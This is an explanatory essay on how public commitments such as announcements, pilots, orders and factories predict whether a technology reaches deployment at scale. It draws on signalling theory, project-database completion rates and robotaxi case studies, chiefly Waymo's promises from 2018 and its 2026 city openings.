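# Announcements, Pilots, Orders and Factories as Predictors of Technology Deployment

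## What deployment at scale means and how to score a predictor

Before a new technology comes into wide use, firms and governments usually commit to it publicly by announcing launch dates, running trials, signing orders and building factories, often years ahead. Forecasters read these acts as signs of what will follow, but some are much more reliable than others. In May 2018, Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, ordered up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans for its planned service of robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver (Korosec 2018, *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo’ Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans*). Fewer than 1,000 of them joined the fleet (Jalopnik, *Waymo's Pacifica Hybrids Are Going Away In Favor Of An All-EV Fleet*). In October 2026, Waymo had 4,000 vehicles of all makes (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

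The order was close to useless as a guide to the number of cars, but anyone who read it only as a sign that Waymo would one day run robotaxis as a business was right. How well a commitment predicts deployment depends on the question being asked, so a forecaster has to decide beforehand what counts as deployment and how to score predictions.

### From prototype to saturation

Deployment at scale means routine use, either paid or budgeted, by a substantial share of potential users, beyond tests and demonstrations. Budgeted use includes cases where no customer pays, such as software that a hospital runs for its own staff.

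News coverage often confuses deployment at scale with several other conditions. A working prototype shows that a device can function, perhaps only once and with its makers standing by. A product on sale is one that buyers can order at a stated price, and it may stay on sale for a decade or more with few takers. A pilot is a limited operation that a firm or agency runs in real conditions to learn whether wider operation is possible. In Waymo's early rider programme of 2017, for example, people around Phoenix could hail a minivan by app, but a human always sat behind the wheel. Saturation comes after deployment at scale, when nearly everyone who will ever want the technology has it.

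Even accounts that set out to separate the stages sometimes combine them. RMI's *Harnessing the Power of S-Curves*, a guide to technology growth from an American energy institute, puts working prototypes and pilots in one phase. For forecasting, it is better to keep them apart, because a prototype tests only the device, while a pilot also tests its surroundings, including whether customers and regulators will cooperate.

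In *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024) divide a technology's growth into four phases. In the formative phase, developers test the technology and adapt it to the market, while use stays in niches and growth is erratic. After takeoff, the technology enters the acceleration phase, in which growth reinforces itself and is roughly exponential. In the stable growth phase, scarce resources and public resistance balance the forces that drive expansion, so yearly additions peak and deployment grows almost linearly. Saturation follows as the technology reaches the limits of its market.

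Take-off typically happens somewhere between 0.1% and 2.5% of the final market. At 30% growth a year, the upper end of what Kazlou and colleagues measured for wind power as it accelerated, a technology needs about twelve years to get from 0.1% to 2.5%. At least 97% of the market still lacks the technology at take-off, so an indicator that correctly predicts take-off may be of little help in predicting when most people will be users.

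It can also be hard to say how large a technology's final market will be. Wind power supplied about 0.7% of the world's electricity in 2007. Kazlou and colleagues count this as 1.8% of wind's final market because they assume that wind could supply at most about 40% of all electricity. Forecasters have decades of data on which to base such an assumption for wind. For robotaxis, the final market might be today's taxi rides or most car journeys, and the same fleet could be past take-off by the first measure and far short of it by the second.

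### The ladder of commitments

In the formative phase there is little use to extrapolate from, and what there is jumps about from year to year. That is the main reason for looking at commitments instead. A commitment is a public act by which a firm or government binds itself, weakly or strongly, to a future deployment. The usual order is this:

1. Announcement: a public statement of a plan, target or date, which costs little to make or withdraw.
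2. Pilot: a limited operation in real conditions, for a restricted area, period or group of users.
3. Order: a buyer's undertaking to take a stated quantity. A firm order carries a penalty or loss for the buyer who withdraws, whereas an option, letter of intent or reservation lets the buyer walk away at little or no cost.
4. Final investment decision (FID): the point at which a project's owners approve its funding and main construction contracts.
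5. Construction: site preparation and the installation of equipment.
6. Operation: the start of commercial service, possibly at low utilisation, which is the share of installed capacity in productive use.

Few technologies climb the ladder in order. Waymo, for example, signed a deal for its minivans before it had opened a ride service to the public. The top rung for one product can also be a middle rung for another. When a battery factory starts production, the batteries have reached the top of their ladder, but the electric cars that need them are only one step closer to deployment.

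Project databases also divide projects into different stages. The *Global Nuclear Power Tracker Methodology*, from the research group Global Energy Monitor, has no separate stage for orders or investment decisions. It has a "pre-construction" status for units whose owners are seeking permits, land rights or financing. The International Energy Agency's database of hydrogen projects does record final investment decisions (FIDs), but since 2023 it has grouped those projects with ones already under construction. A completion rate "after FID" for hydrogen therefore includes some plants already being built, and will overstate the rate for projects that have only reached FID if plants under construction are more likely to be finished.

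### Measures of a good predictor

The completion rate is the share of announced, ordered or started capacity that is eventually delivered. It can differ if projects are counted instead of capacity. In the United States, developers of large power plants must apply to connect to the transmission grid, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) tracks these applications. About 19% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2019 were in commercial operation by the end of 2024, but they made up only 13% of the capacity, so smaller projects evidently got through more often. Some studies report a failure rate instead. Kazlou and colleagues find that 88% of the carbon capture capacity planned from 1972 to 2017 failed, which is a completion rate of 12%.

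The on-time rate is the share delivered by the date first given. It can be far lower than the completion rate, and it also differs from a third measure, delivered size against promised size. Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, is an example. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2024) followed individual projects through yearly editions of the International Energy Agency's database, where each project keeps its reference number. The final version of the study counts 4.3 gigawatts that developers had, by 2021, promised for 2023. New capacity in 2023 came to 0.3 gigawatts, or 7% of the promise, but virtually none of the promised 4.3 gigawatts arrived on time. The plants that did open had been scheduled for 2023 only after the 2021 count, some of them after missing an earlier date. Dividing total delivered capacity by total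 promised capacity wrongly counts these plants toward the earlier promises, and only tracking individual projects removes that error.

Lead time is the time between an indicator's appearance and the deployment it predicts. Successful carbon capture projects take about five years from announcement to completion. Lead times also change. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical American power plant completed in 2008 had applied for its grid connection 22 months earlier, while the typical plant completed in 2024 had applied 55 months earlier. A forecaster using the 2008 interval would have expected the 2024 plants almost three years too early. These figures cover only completed projects, so they don't measure how long developers wait before abandoning the others.

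None of these measures shows whether the indicator added to what the forecaster already knew. Judging that requires the base rate, which is the share of technologies or projects of a given kind that succeed, regardless of any particular evidence. Suppose that 90 of 100 projects succeed, and that a press release preceded 81 of the 90 successes and 9 of the 10 failures. Of the 90 projects with press releases, 81 succeeded, or 90%. This equals the base rate, so the press releases did not help predict which projects would succeed.

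The likelihood ratio captures the difference. It measures how much more often an indicator appears before successes than before failures:

likelihood ratio = (share of successes with the indicator) ÷ (share of failures with the indicator)

For the press release it is 90% ÷ 90%, or 1, which means no information. The ratio acts on the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after seeing the indicator = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

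Now take a harder field, again with invented numbers, where 1,000 projects start and 100 reach scale.

| | Reached scale | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the indicator | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Without it | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Here the completion rate after the indicator is only 50%, far below the rate after a press release. But the indicator is a much better predictor, because it preceded 60% of successes and under 7% of failures. That is a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds of success from 1:9 to 1:1. Forty of the hundred successes came without the indicator (bottom row), so its absence lowers the chance of success from 10% to about 5% but does not rule it out.

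Some real indicators are stronger evidence when absent than when present. A large American power plant cannot open without a grid connection, so nearly every plant that opens has first applied for one. An application is weak evidence that a plant will open, because only 13% of the capacity in applications gets built. But a plant that has not yet applied will almost certainly not be running next year.

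The next step after an application is a signed connection agreement. The American Public Power Association, reporting the laboratory's July 2026 figures, puts the withdrawal rate after signing above 40%, so fewer than 60% of signed projects get built. The odds of completion are about 13 to 87 for an application alone, so signing has a likelihood ratio of at most about 10. This ceiling is loose because the two percentages may not cover the same set of projects, but it shows that a commitment that fails two times in five can still be strong evidence that a project will be built.

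Likelihood ratios are scarce in practice because registers of announced projects omit those that went ahead or were abandoned without an announcement. One can use these registers to calculate a completion rate for announcements and to compare later stages with earlier ones. One cannot multiply the ratios for successive stages as if each were independent evidence. A project that reaches its investment decision has normally been announced already, so the announcement adds little information once the decision is known.

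### Traps in the evidence

A collection of cases from news archives will lean towards failures, because successes attract less coverage. When Waymo retired its minivans, both Jalopnik and 9to5Google brought up the 2018 order and how little came of it. Had all the vans arrived, the order would hardly have been worth mentioning. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and data-centre industry, complains that reports of delays in AI data centres treat baseless announcements as real projects and overlook sites that are on schedule. The firm sells analysis of the same market, and its chief example of a good forecast matches the operator's own guidance, not a finished building. But it is right that the choice of projects to count matters. If empty announcements are included, the failure rate depends mostly on how many of them the compiler collected.

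Lists can also overstate success by leaving out cancelled projects. The first release of Global Energy Monitor's nuclear tracker, in January 2023, included no cancelled reactors. That October, Global Energy Monitor added more than 500 gigawatts of them, all of which would have been missing from a completion rate based on the first release. Researchers can avoid both biases by fixing the list at a given date and following every entry on it, as Odenweller and Ueckerdt did with hydrogen.

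Unfinished projects cannot be scored yet, so until they are resolved, the completion rate of a group of projects is only known as a range. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reports that, of the capacity developers asked to connect to the grid from 2000 to 2019, 13% had been built by the end of 2024, 77% had been withdrawn and 10% was still active. The final completion rate must therefore be between 13% and 23%. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but for a more recent group it can run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Leaving out the unfinished projects would bias the result, because the projects that have been built or withdrawn are not representative of the rest. If developers who give up do so within two years and those who build need five, then after three years every resolved project is a failure.

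Scoring only old groups is the safe course, but a rate from the 2000s and 2010s may not describe the projects now in the queue. American regulators reformed the connection process in 2023, and developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of requests in 2025. The American Public Power Association quotes the laboratory's view that it is too early to understand the reforms' full effect.

Delayed and cancelled projects also look alike for years. Owners seldom declare a project dead while they might still revive or sell it, so database compilers have to infer cancellation from a lack of news. Global Energy Monitor classes a reactor project as shelved after two years without visible progress, and as cancelled after four. The hydrogen study classes projects as "disappeared" if they were in one edition of the database but missing from later ones. This category includes cancellations, but a project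 may drop out for other reasons. Of the capacity that developers had by 2021 promised for 2023, Odenweller and Ueckerdt classed 14% as disappeared and 86% as delayed. The on-time rate was therefore about zero, but the eventual completion rate could be almost anything up to 86%, depending on how many of the delayed plants open. One way to avoid the guesswork is to choose a horizon in advance, such as three years after the first promised date, and measure the share of capacity running by then. A plant that opens in the fourth year counts as a failure at that horizon and a success at a longer one, regardless of how its owners described it in the meantime.

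## Why a costly commitment should say more than a cheap one

Completion rates and likelihood ratios record how past commitments turned out. They do not explain why one kind of commitment is better evidence than another, and without an explanation a forecaster cannot judge whether a rate from power plants will hold for robotaxis. The usual explanation is that firms do not put large sums behind things they expect to fail. That reasoning rests on four premises:

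1. The party making the commitment knows something about the outcome that outsiders do not, or can itself bring the outcome about.
2. The commitment costs more to a party that expects to fail than to one that expects to succeed.
3. The party making the commitment bears that cost.
4. What the party knows about is the thing that would stop deployment.

When all four hold, the commitment should have a likelihood ratio above 1. Real commitments often meet some of these conditions and miss others.

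### A cost that deters only the doubtful

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In his main example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. Reaching y* costs the less productive workers y*, so they don't go to school if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive workers half of y*, so they do go if y* is below 2. At any threshold between 1 and 2, the employer can tell the two groups apart by their schooling, even though schooling makes neither group more productive.

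If schooling cost both groups the same, both would buy it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing. Economists call an outcome where the groups behave differently a separating equilibrium, and one where they behave alike a pooling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that both are usually possible in the same market, so theory alone is seldom enough to tell how much a signal reveals.

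A deposit that a firm forfeits on withdrawal can work like schooling in Spence's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each plan to deploy a machine. One privately puts its chance of deploying at 80% and the other at 20%. A firm gains $10 million, through cheaper loans and easier hiring, if outsiders believe in its plan. Either firm can pledge a sum K that it forfeits if it does not deploy. The pledge costs the confident firm 0.2K on average and the doubtful firm 0.8K. If K is between $12.5 million and $50 million, only the confident firm gains by pledging. Below that range both firms pledge, and above it neither does.

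A large commitment is therefore good evidence only if it costs a firm more when its product fails. If a launch event costs $9 million whether or not the machine sells, a firm that expects to succeed and one that expects to fail will both hold one, and outsiders will learn nothing about either. A factory is better evidence because it keeps its value if the product sells and may lose most of it otherwise.

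### What free talk can convey

An announcement with no money behind it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer can give her a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim. A firm looking for investors is usually in a similar position to Sally in the second case, since it wants them to expect success whether or not it does.

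Speakers often want to exaggerate, but only a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker can still convey rough information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm knows how many vehicles it will deploy, from 0 to 100. Outsiders consider every number equally likely, and the firm wants them to expect 10 more than the truth. No exact forecast is credible, because if outsiders subtracted 10 from every claim, the firm would add 20.

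Two vague claims can still be credible, however. Outsiders take "a small fleet" to mean 0 to 30 vehicles and expect 15 on average. They take "a large fleet" to mean 30 to 100 and expect 65. A firm that will deploy 20 vehicles would like them to expect 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "small". The dividing line is 30 because a firm that will deploy exactly 30 vehicles would like outsiders to expect 40, halfway between 15 and 65. If the firm wanted them to overestimate by 25 or more, even these vague claims would not be credible.

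A precise date in a free announcement therefore deserves no more belief than a vague one, unless missing the date would hurt the firm. It often would, because investors remember missed dates and shareholders sue over them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this middle ground, where a speaker can lie but is penalized for it, and most company announcements probably belong there.

Announcing a plan can also make it more likely to happen. Farrell and Rabin call a statement of intention self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. If a carmaker announces an electric model and this persuades other firms to build chargers, the model becomes more profitable. But the carmaker might want the chargers even if it had not yet decided whether to build the car, so the announcement does not prove that it has decided.

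### Optimists and trial balloons

The reasoning so far depends on the firm knowing its own chances, but it may be wrong about them. A costly pledge deters firms that expect to fail, but a firm that mistakenly expects to succeed will still sign orders and start building. The best counterargument is that large sums involve lenders and boards who do not share the firm's enthusiasm and who ask for test results before they approve a factory, whereas nobody asks for them before a press release. Even optimistic managers tend to know things that outsiders do not, such as how often their prototype breaks down.

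Managers may also announce a plan to find out what others think of it. Cao, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies*, find that firms adjust their investments in AI and green technology to the stock market's reaction to their announcements. They searched earnings calls and 8-K filings, in which American listed companies report important events, for statements of future investment plans. They compared the share price's movement over about five days, adjusted for the movement of the whole market, with the change in the firm's investment from the year before the statement to the year after. For AI, they measured investment by the number of AI jobs the firm advertised. Hiring tended to grow more after a favourable reaction than after an unfavourable one.

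The researchers argue that the link between share price and later investment does not arise simply because investors foresaw which firms would invest and bid up their shares. Nearly half of the announcements were followed by a fall in the share price, and the link was stronger in those cases. Investors who dislike a plan are not simply predicting that the firm will carry it out. Jie He, one of the four researchers, adds in *How Do Corporate Managers Invest in AI and Green Technologies* that the pattern did not appear for conventional technologies, where managers presumably had less to learn from the market.

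So firms make some announcements to test reactions, and their plans depend partly on the response. The effect is small, though. *Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies* (Cao, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024, earlier draft) examines 48,181 statements about AI. A reaction one standard deviation better was associated with about 0.8% more AI job advertisements, roughly 9% of the average increase, so most of the variation in hiring must have come from other sources. Job advertisements are also far from deployment at scale, since a firm can hire engineers for years without putting a product into use.

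In the same draft, firms that expanded their investment after a bad reaction from investors had significantly worse share returns over the next two or three years than firms that cut back. This is some evidence of over-optimism, since investors had apparently noticed something that managers had missed or discounted. The draft also argues that the announcements must have been informative, because investors would have had no reason to mark the shares down if every firm announced an expansion regardless of its real intentions. This is a fair argument that announcements gave investors information about firms' spending, but it does not show that the technologies later succeeded.

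### Waiting, rivals and hedges

A firm that cannot undo an investment can choose to wait and learn more before deciding. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived a rule for when it should stop waiting:

invest now only if cost of delay > (chance that later news will reveal a mistake) × (size of the mistake)

Suppose that delaying a factory by a year would cost a firm $5 million. If the firm builds now, there is a 30% chance that next year's news will make it regret the decision enough to pay $40 million to undo it. The expected regret is $12 million, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the firm should wait even if the factory looks profitable on average. Good news does not enter the calculation, because a firm that waits can still build when the news is good. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that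 under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

This is another reason to take irreversible investments seriously, because a firm that goes ahead with one has probably concluded that the project will do much better than break even. It also means that a lack of factories is weaker evidence against a technology than it looks, since firms that believe in the technology may still be waiting for a regulator's decision or a competitor's results.

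Competition can make a firm build sooner without changing its opinion of the technology. If a rival might take the best site or the biggest customer next year, the cost of delay in the example could rise from $5 million to $15 million, enough to make the firm build at once. A firm may also announce a plan just to keep others out. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that costless announcements can partly coordinate firms thinking of entering a market with room for only one, so an announcement can be useful to a firm even if it never builds anything.

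Rivals' announcements can lead a firm to abandon a planned project even when the technology is proven. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied announced capacity expansions in eleven North American pulp and paper industries. Firms were more likely to abandon an expansion if rivals then announced unexpected projects, but only in the less concentrated industries.

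A firm that builds to get ahead of its rivals must still believe there is a market worth winning, because it loses the money if there is none. Pre-emption weakens a commitment more as evidence about the timing and the particular firm than as evidence about the technology.

Buyers may also commit to things they never use, as a hedge. A power company that needs one new plant might reserve a small nuclear reactor, a gas turbine and a large battery, intending to keep whichever is ready first. The company is sincere about each reservation, but at most one of the three will become a plant. The reservations are still some evidence, because hedging costs money and a buyer pays only for options that have some chance of working. A forecaster can roughly correct for hedging by comparing a buyer's total orders for competing technologies with what the buyer needs.

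### Other people's money

The deposit in the earlier example separated the two firms because each risked its own money. Suppose K is $40 million and a government agrees to cover 80% of any loss. Each firm now risks $8 million, which is below the $12.5 million needed to deter the doubtful one, so both make the pledge. The pledge no longer distinguishes the firms, even though the announced sum is the same. Managers who spend shareholders' money, and founders who spend their investors' money, may have similarly little to lose.

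Companies can keep spending real money on a technology that brings little benefit. *When Do AI and Emerging Technologies Shape Climate Investment?* (Cao, Park and colleagues, 2026) used language models to identify climate-technology projects in company press releases. It found that specialised environmental technologies produced, on average, neither financial returns nor a measurable environmental benefit.

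Subsidised projects can still be useful to a forecaster, because whoever pays has a reason to check the project's prospects. A government's commitment is also evidence because the government can keep paying until the plants open. This evidence is weaker because governments often want jobs or a domestic industry as well, and a half-empty factory can provide jobs for years.

A penalty in a contract may also cost less than it seems. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. This commits him unless the seller offers the third party a small sum to release him. Schelling argued that a contractual penalty only transfers money from one person to another, so the parties can agree to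 drop it. A supplier hoping for the next order may well let a customer out of the current one. Once a firm has poured concrete, no counterparty can hand the money back. For equal sums, then, a factory under construction should be stronger evidence than an order.

Even starting construction does not commit a firm to finishing. Pindyck analysed the decision to start or continue building a nuclear power plant in the 1980s, when the total cost of construction was highly uncertain. The owner of such a plant faces this choice again as the bills arrive, and the money already spent is no reason to continue.

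### Shared mistakes

A firm may know its own business well and still be wrong about what will stop deployment. Spence noted that a signal can be informative for only some jobs, because its cost may vary with some abilities and not others. Similarly, a carmaker's new factory is good evidence that the carmaker can build the car. It is much weaker evidence that regulators will allow the car on the road or that people will want to ride in it, because the carmaker may know little more about either than anyone else does.

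The problem is worse when a whole industry relies on the same belief. If ten manufacturers build factories because they have all read the same demand forecast, together the factories provide little more evidence than one would. In Bernanke's model, rational firms facing the same uncertainty all wait, then invest at about the same time when it lifts. Firms also copy one another in informational cascades, where each firm follows those before it and disregards its own information, so later commitments add no new evidence. In a model of talk between investors, Gossner and Melissas (2003) found that firms' statements are less credible when firms can learn by watching each other.

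The best defence against shared mistakes is to look for commitments from parties that face different obstacles. An insurer that covers driverless cars at an ordinary price has studied accidents. A city that replaces parking spaces with pick-up points has thought about traffic and voters. These commitments can still all be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Four questions to ask of any commitment

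These conditions suggest four questions that a forecaster can usually answer from public information.

1. **How much money is at risk?** The relevant sum is what the party would lose on failure, compared with what it gains from being believed. A deposit of $5 million may be a serious matter for a small firm and a cheap advertisement for a large one.
2. **How easily can the party reverse it?** A contract that the parties can renegotiate, or a building that would suit other products, leaves a way out. Specialised equipment does not.
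3. **How specific is it?** A commitment to a place, date and quantity makes failure visible. Schelling argued that a party can stake its reputation only if others can see both the promise and the outcome. Waymo's 2018 order for "up to" 62,000 minivans had a ceiling but no floor, so a small delivery did not break it.
4. **Who loses if it fails?** The answer may be the party itself, its shareholders, its supplier or the taxpayer.

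A company can make a large commitment over a specific period without committing to deployment. In one example from Cao and colleagues' sample, Ford filed a notice in February 2017 that it would invest $1 billion over five years to develop a virtual driver for its autonomous vehicles. Ford could have kept this commitment in full without a single car ever carrying a passenger, because the money was for development.

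None of the four questions tests whether the party knows about the real obstacle. To judge that, the forecaster has to consider what has stopped similar technologies before and whether the party could know about it.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 projects, 200 reach deployment at scale, a base rate of 20%, or odds of 1:4. The table shows how that chance changes when the forecaster sees only one indicator.

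| Indicator | Seen before successes | Seen before failures | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 24% |
| Order | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Factory under construction | 80% | 15% | 5.33 | 57% |

The order, for example, multiplies the odds of 0.25 by 3 to give 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%. The announcement adds only four percentage points because most of the failures were announced too.

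If a project has all three indicators, multiplying the ratios gives 1.29 × 3 × 5.33, or about 21, which would raise the chance of success to 84%. But this treats the indicators as independent evidence, which they are not if one causes another.

Suppose that the manufacturer starts building its factory, and its sales staff then go out to find buyers for what the factory will make. They win orders for 65% of the factories, whether or not the project later succeeds. The 1,000 projects might then divide like this:

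| | Succeeded | Failed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and order | 104 | 78 | 57% |
| Factory only | 56 | 42 | 57% |
| Order only | 16 | 82 | 16% |
| Neither | 24 | 598 | 4% |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 20% |

As in the earlier table, orders preceded 120 of the 200 successes (60%) and 160 of the 800 failures (20%). But once the forecaster knows about the factory, the chance of success is 57% with or without an order. Multiplying the ratios for the order and the factory would have given 80%. If every firm that builds a factory announces it first, the announcement adds no information either, so a project with all three indicators still has a 57% chance, not the 84% that multiplying all three ratios would give.

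The order is not useless in general. Among projects without a factory, it raises the chance of success from about 6% to 16%. The correct way to add an indicator is to measure its likelihood ratio only among projects that already have the earlier ones:

ratio for the order, given a factory = (share of successful factory projects with an order) ÷ (share of failed factory projects with an order)

Here that is 65% ÷ 65%, or 1.

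Causation can also run the other way, when a supplier builds a factory because it already has an order. The factory then mostly reflects the buyer's judgement, and it adds evidence beyond the order only to the extent that the supplier made its own checks before spending the money.

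## Announcements and target dates

Announcements cost firms less than pilots, orders or factories, and they come in four common kinds. A product date is a promise that a named product or service will be available by a certain time. A sales target is the number or share of units a firm expects customers to buy. A capacity target is the output a firm plans to be able to produce, whether or not anyone buys it. In a partnership announcement, two or more firms declare that they will work together, often without giving a quantity or date.

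The four kinds of announcement fail in different ways. A firm can meet a product date by delivering a few cars, and it can meet a capacity target with enough money, but a sales target also depends on customers. Partnerships are the hardest to score because they may not set a definite target. BMW and Daimler, for example, began pooling their work on automated driving in 2019 and suspended the arrangement a year later.

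### The driverless cars of 2020

In the late 2010s, carmakers and technology companies made many promises about driverless cars. Gizmodo looked back at some of them in 2021, and Rinehart (2024) did the same in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The table compares ten promises with what existed on each target date.

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | What existed by then |
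|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2015 | The project's head aimed to spare his 11-year-old son from ever needing a driving licence | Late 2019 | Free driverless rides at certain hours in some Phoenix suburbs |
| Baidu, 2015 | Self-driving cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | None on sale; robotaxi trials with safety drivers |
| Toyota, 2015 | Cars that drive themselves on highways | 2020 | None; a system that the driver must supervise followed in April 2021 |
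| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis without steering wheels | 2021 | Trials with safety drivers |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Almost none |
| Honda, 2017 | A car that drives itself in limited conditions | 2020 | None; Honda delivered it in March 2021 |
| GM, January 2018 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2019 | None in service |
| Uber, January 2018 | Self-driving cars in ordinary service | Mid-2019 | Tests only |
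| Waymo, 2018 | Driverless rides for the public in Phoenix | End of 2018 | Paid rides with a trained driver in the car |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | None |

None of the ten firms kept its promise on time. Within three years of their deadlines, Waymo and Honda had clearly succeeded, and GM and perhaps Toyota had partly succeeded. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, 22 months late, and Honda was about three months late. GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, but in cars with steering wheels, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024.

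The list leans towards failures because both articles aimed to show how much the industry had overpromised. Rinehart recalls citing Musk's predictions whenever he wanted to argue that AI was overhyped. But overpromising was common across the industry. In Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, the engineer Steven Shladover recalls that virtually every major carmaker and technology company predicted widespread deployment by 2020. If nearly all of them announced similar dates, the announcements had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for picking the eventual leader, so they could not help a forecaster tell Waymo from Ford.

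Honda's near miss shows how much the score depends on wording. Rinehart counts Honda among the firms that promised self-driving cars for 2020 and failed, while Gizmodo praises it for setting a reasonable target and almost meeting it. Honda's target was a Level 3 car, which drives itself in certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over. The car it delivered did that in slow traffic on Japanese expressways, so Honda nearly kept its promise, but it leased out only 100 of the cars, far short of deployment at scale.

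Waymo opened its service in December 2018, as planned, but with trained drivers on board instead of the driverless cars it had promised. *Lofty promises for autonomous cars unfulfilled* (The Business Standard, 2019) reports that most of Waymo's cars around Phoenix still had those drivers at the end of 2019. A forecaster who had recorded only "Waymo launches in 2018" would have counted this as a success. Forecasters can avoid this error by recording what was promised as well as the date, in this case whether anyone would be behind the wheel.

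A firm does not always lose by missing a date it announced. Dan Albert, a historian of the American car quoted in the same article, said that Tesla customers who had paid $3,500 in advance for full autonomy had in effect given the company an interest-free loan. Retractions are more credible, because a firm gains little by lowering expectations unless it believes they are too high. Shladover notes that by 2018 the heads of Waymo, GM, Ford and the start-up Aurora were publicly tempering their earlier optimism. Musk made his promise of a million robotaxis in 2019. Anyone who gave the retractions more weight than that promise would have correctly forecast that the robotaxis would not arrive in 2020.

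Independent forecasters did not always do better. In 2016, *Business Insider* forecast that there would be 10 million self-driving cars in 2020. In a 2017 report quoted by Gizmodo, the consulting firm McKinsey expected cars that needed no driver within mapped areas to appear within five years, but warned that validating them might take years longer. McKinsey was right on both points, and the limit to particular areas was the important part of its forecast.

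### Waymo's openings in 2026

By late 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in five American metropolitan areas, and its promises had become much narrower. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), a company post from November, named five cities that would open to riders in 2026. Waymo (2025) had already given the same year for Washington, D.C., in March, and the company added Las Vegas and San Diego in early November. London and Detroit bring the total to ten cities.

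| City | Opening date promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 2026 | Opened in January |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 2026 | Opened in February |
| San Diego | 2026 | Opened on 1 September |
| Las Vegas | Summer 2026 | Opened in mid-September |
| London | Pilot in April 2026, commercial service in September | No permit by mid-September |
| Detroit | 2026 | Still testing in early November |
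| Washington, D.C. | 2026 | Council committee rejected the necessary bill in November |

Seven of the ten opened on schedule. Las Vegas is a close call. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) promised a service there "beginning next summer", and Chen (2026), in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*, reported the opening on 14 September, which is in summer only if the season runs to the equinox. Detroit is also debatable. A Waymo spokesperson told InsideEVs (2025) that the company intended to open there in 2026, but Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, reported that it had given no timeline there. Without Detroit, seven of nine opened on schedule. Denver, Nashville and Tampa also opened to riders in 2026, and adding them to the original ten as kept promises would make the count ten of thirteen.

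Waymo's openings were small at first. In February, its *Ready to Ride* (2026) said that selected app users in the four new cities would receive invitations. Waymo admitted everyone in Dallas only in August (Waymo, 2026), and in San Antonio and San Diego in October. According to Bloomberg figures relayed in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars on 1 September, Dallas had 100, and San Antonio and San Diego had dozens each. An announcement that a city will open is therefore a much smaller promise than Ford's or Lyft's, and easier to keep.

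Waymo was also very likely to keep most of its five-city promise, because it had nearly finished the work when it made the announcement. Driverless cars started running without passengers in Miami that day and were due in the other four cities within weeks. The Miami promise is a better test if scored from December 2024, when Waymo first named 2026 for the city.

In Washington and London, the remaining steps were up to governments. Transport Topics (2025) reported at the time of the Washington announcement that the city's rules required a safety driver and that Waymo's executives were confident they could persuade regulators to change them. In November 2026, a committee voted down the bill that would have changed the rules (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reports that an operator in London needs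 a government listing that its vehicle is safe to drive itself, a passenger permit, and the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. As of late August, nobody had obtained any of the three.

The British government missed its target of having robotaxis in London by spring 2026, according to *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026). In September, there was a launch party for 12 cars from the British company Wayve on the Uber app, but each car had a driver in the front seat. The service launched in Phoenix in 2018 was not driverless either.

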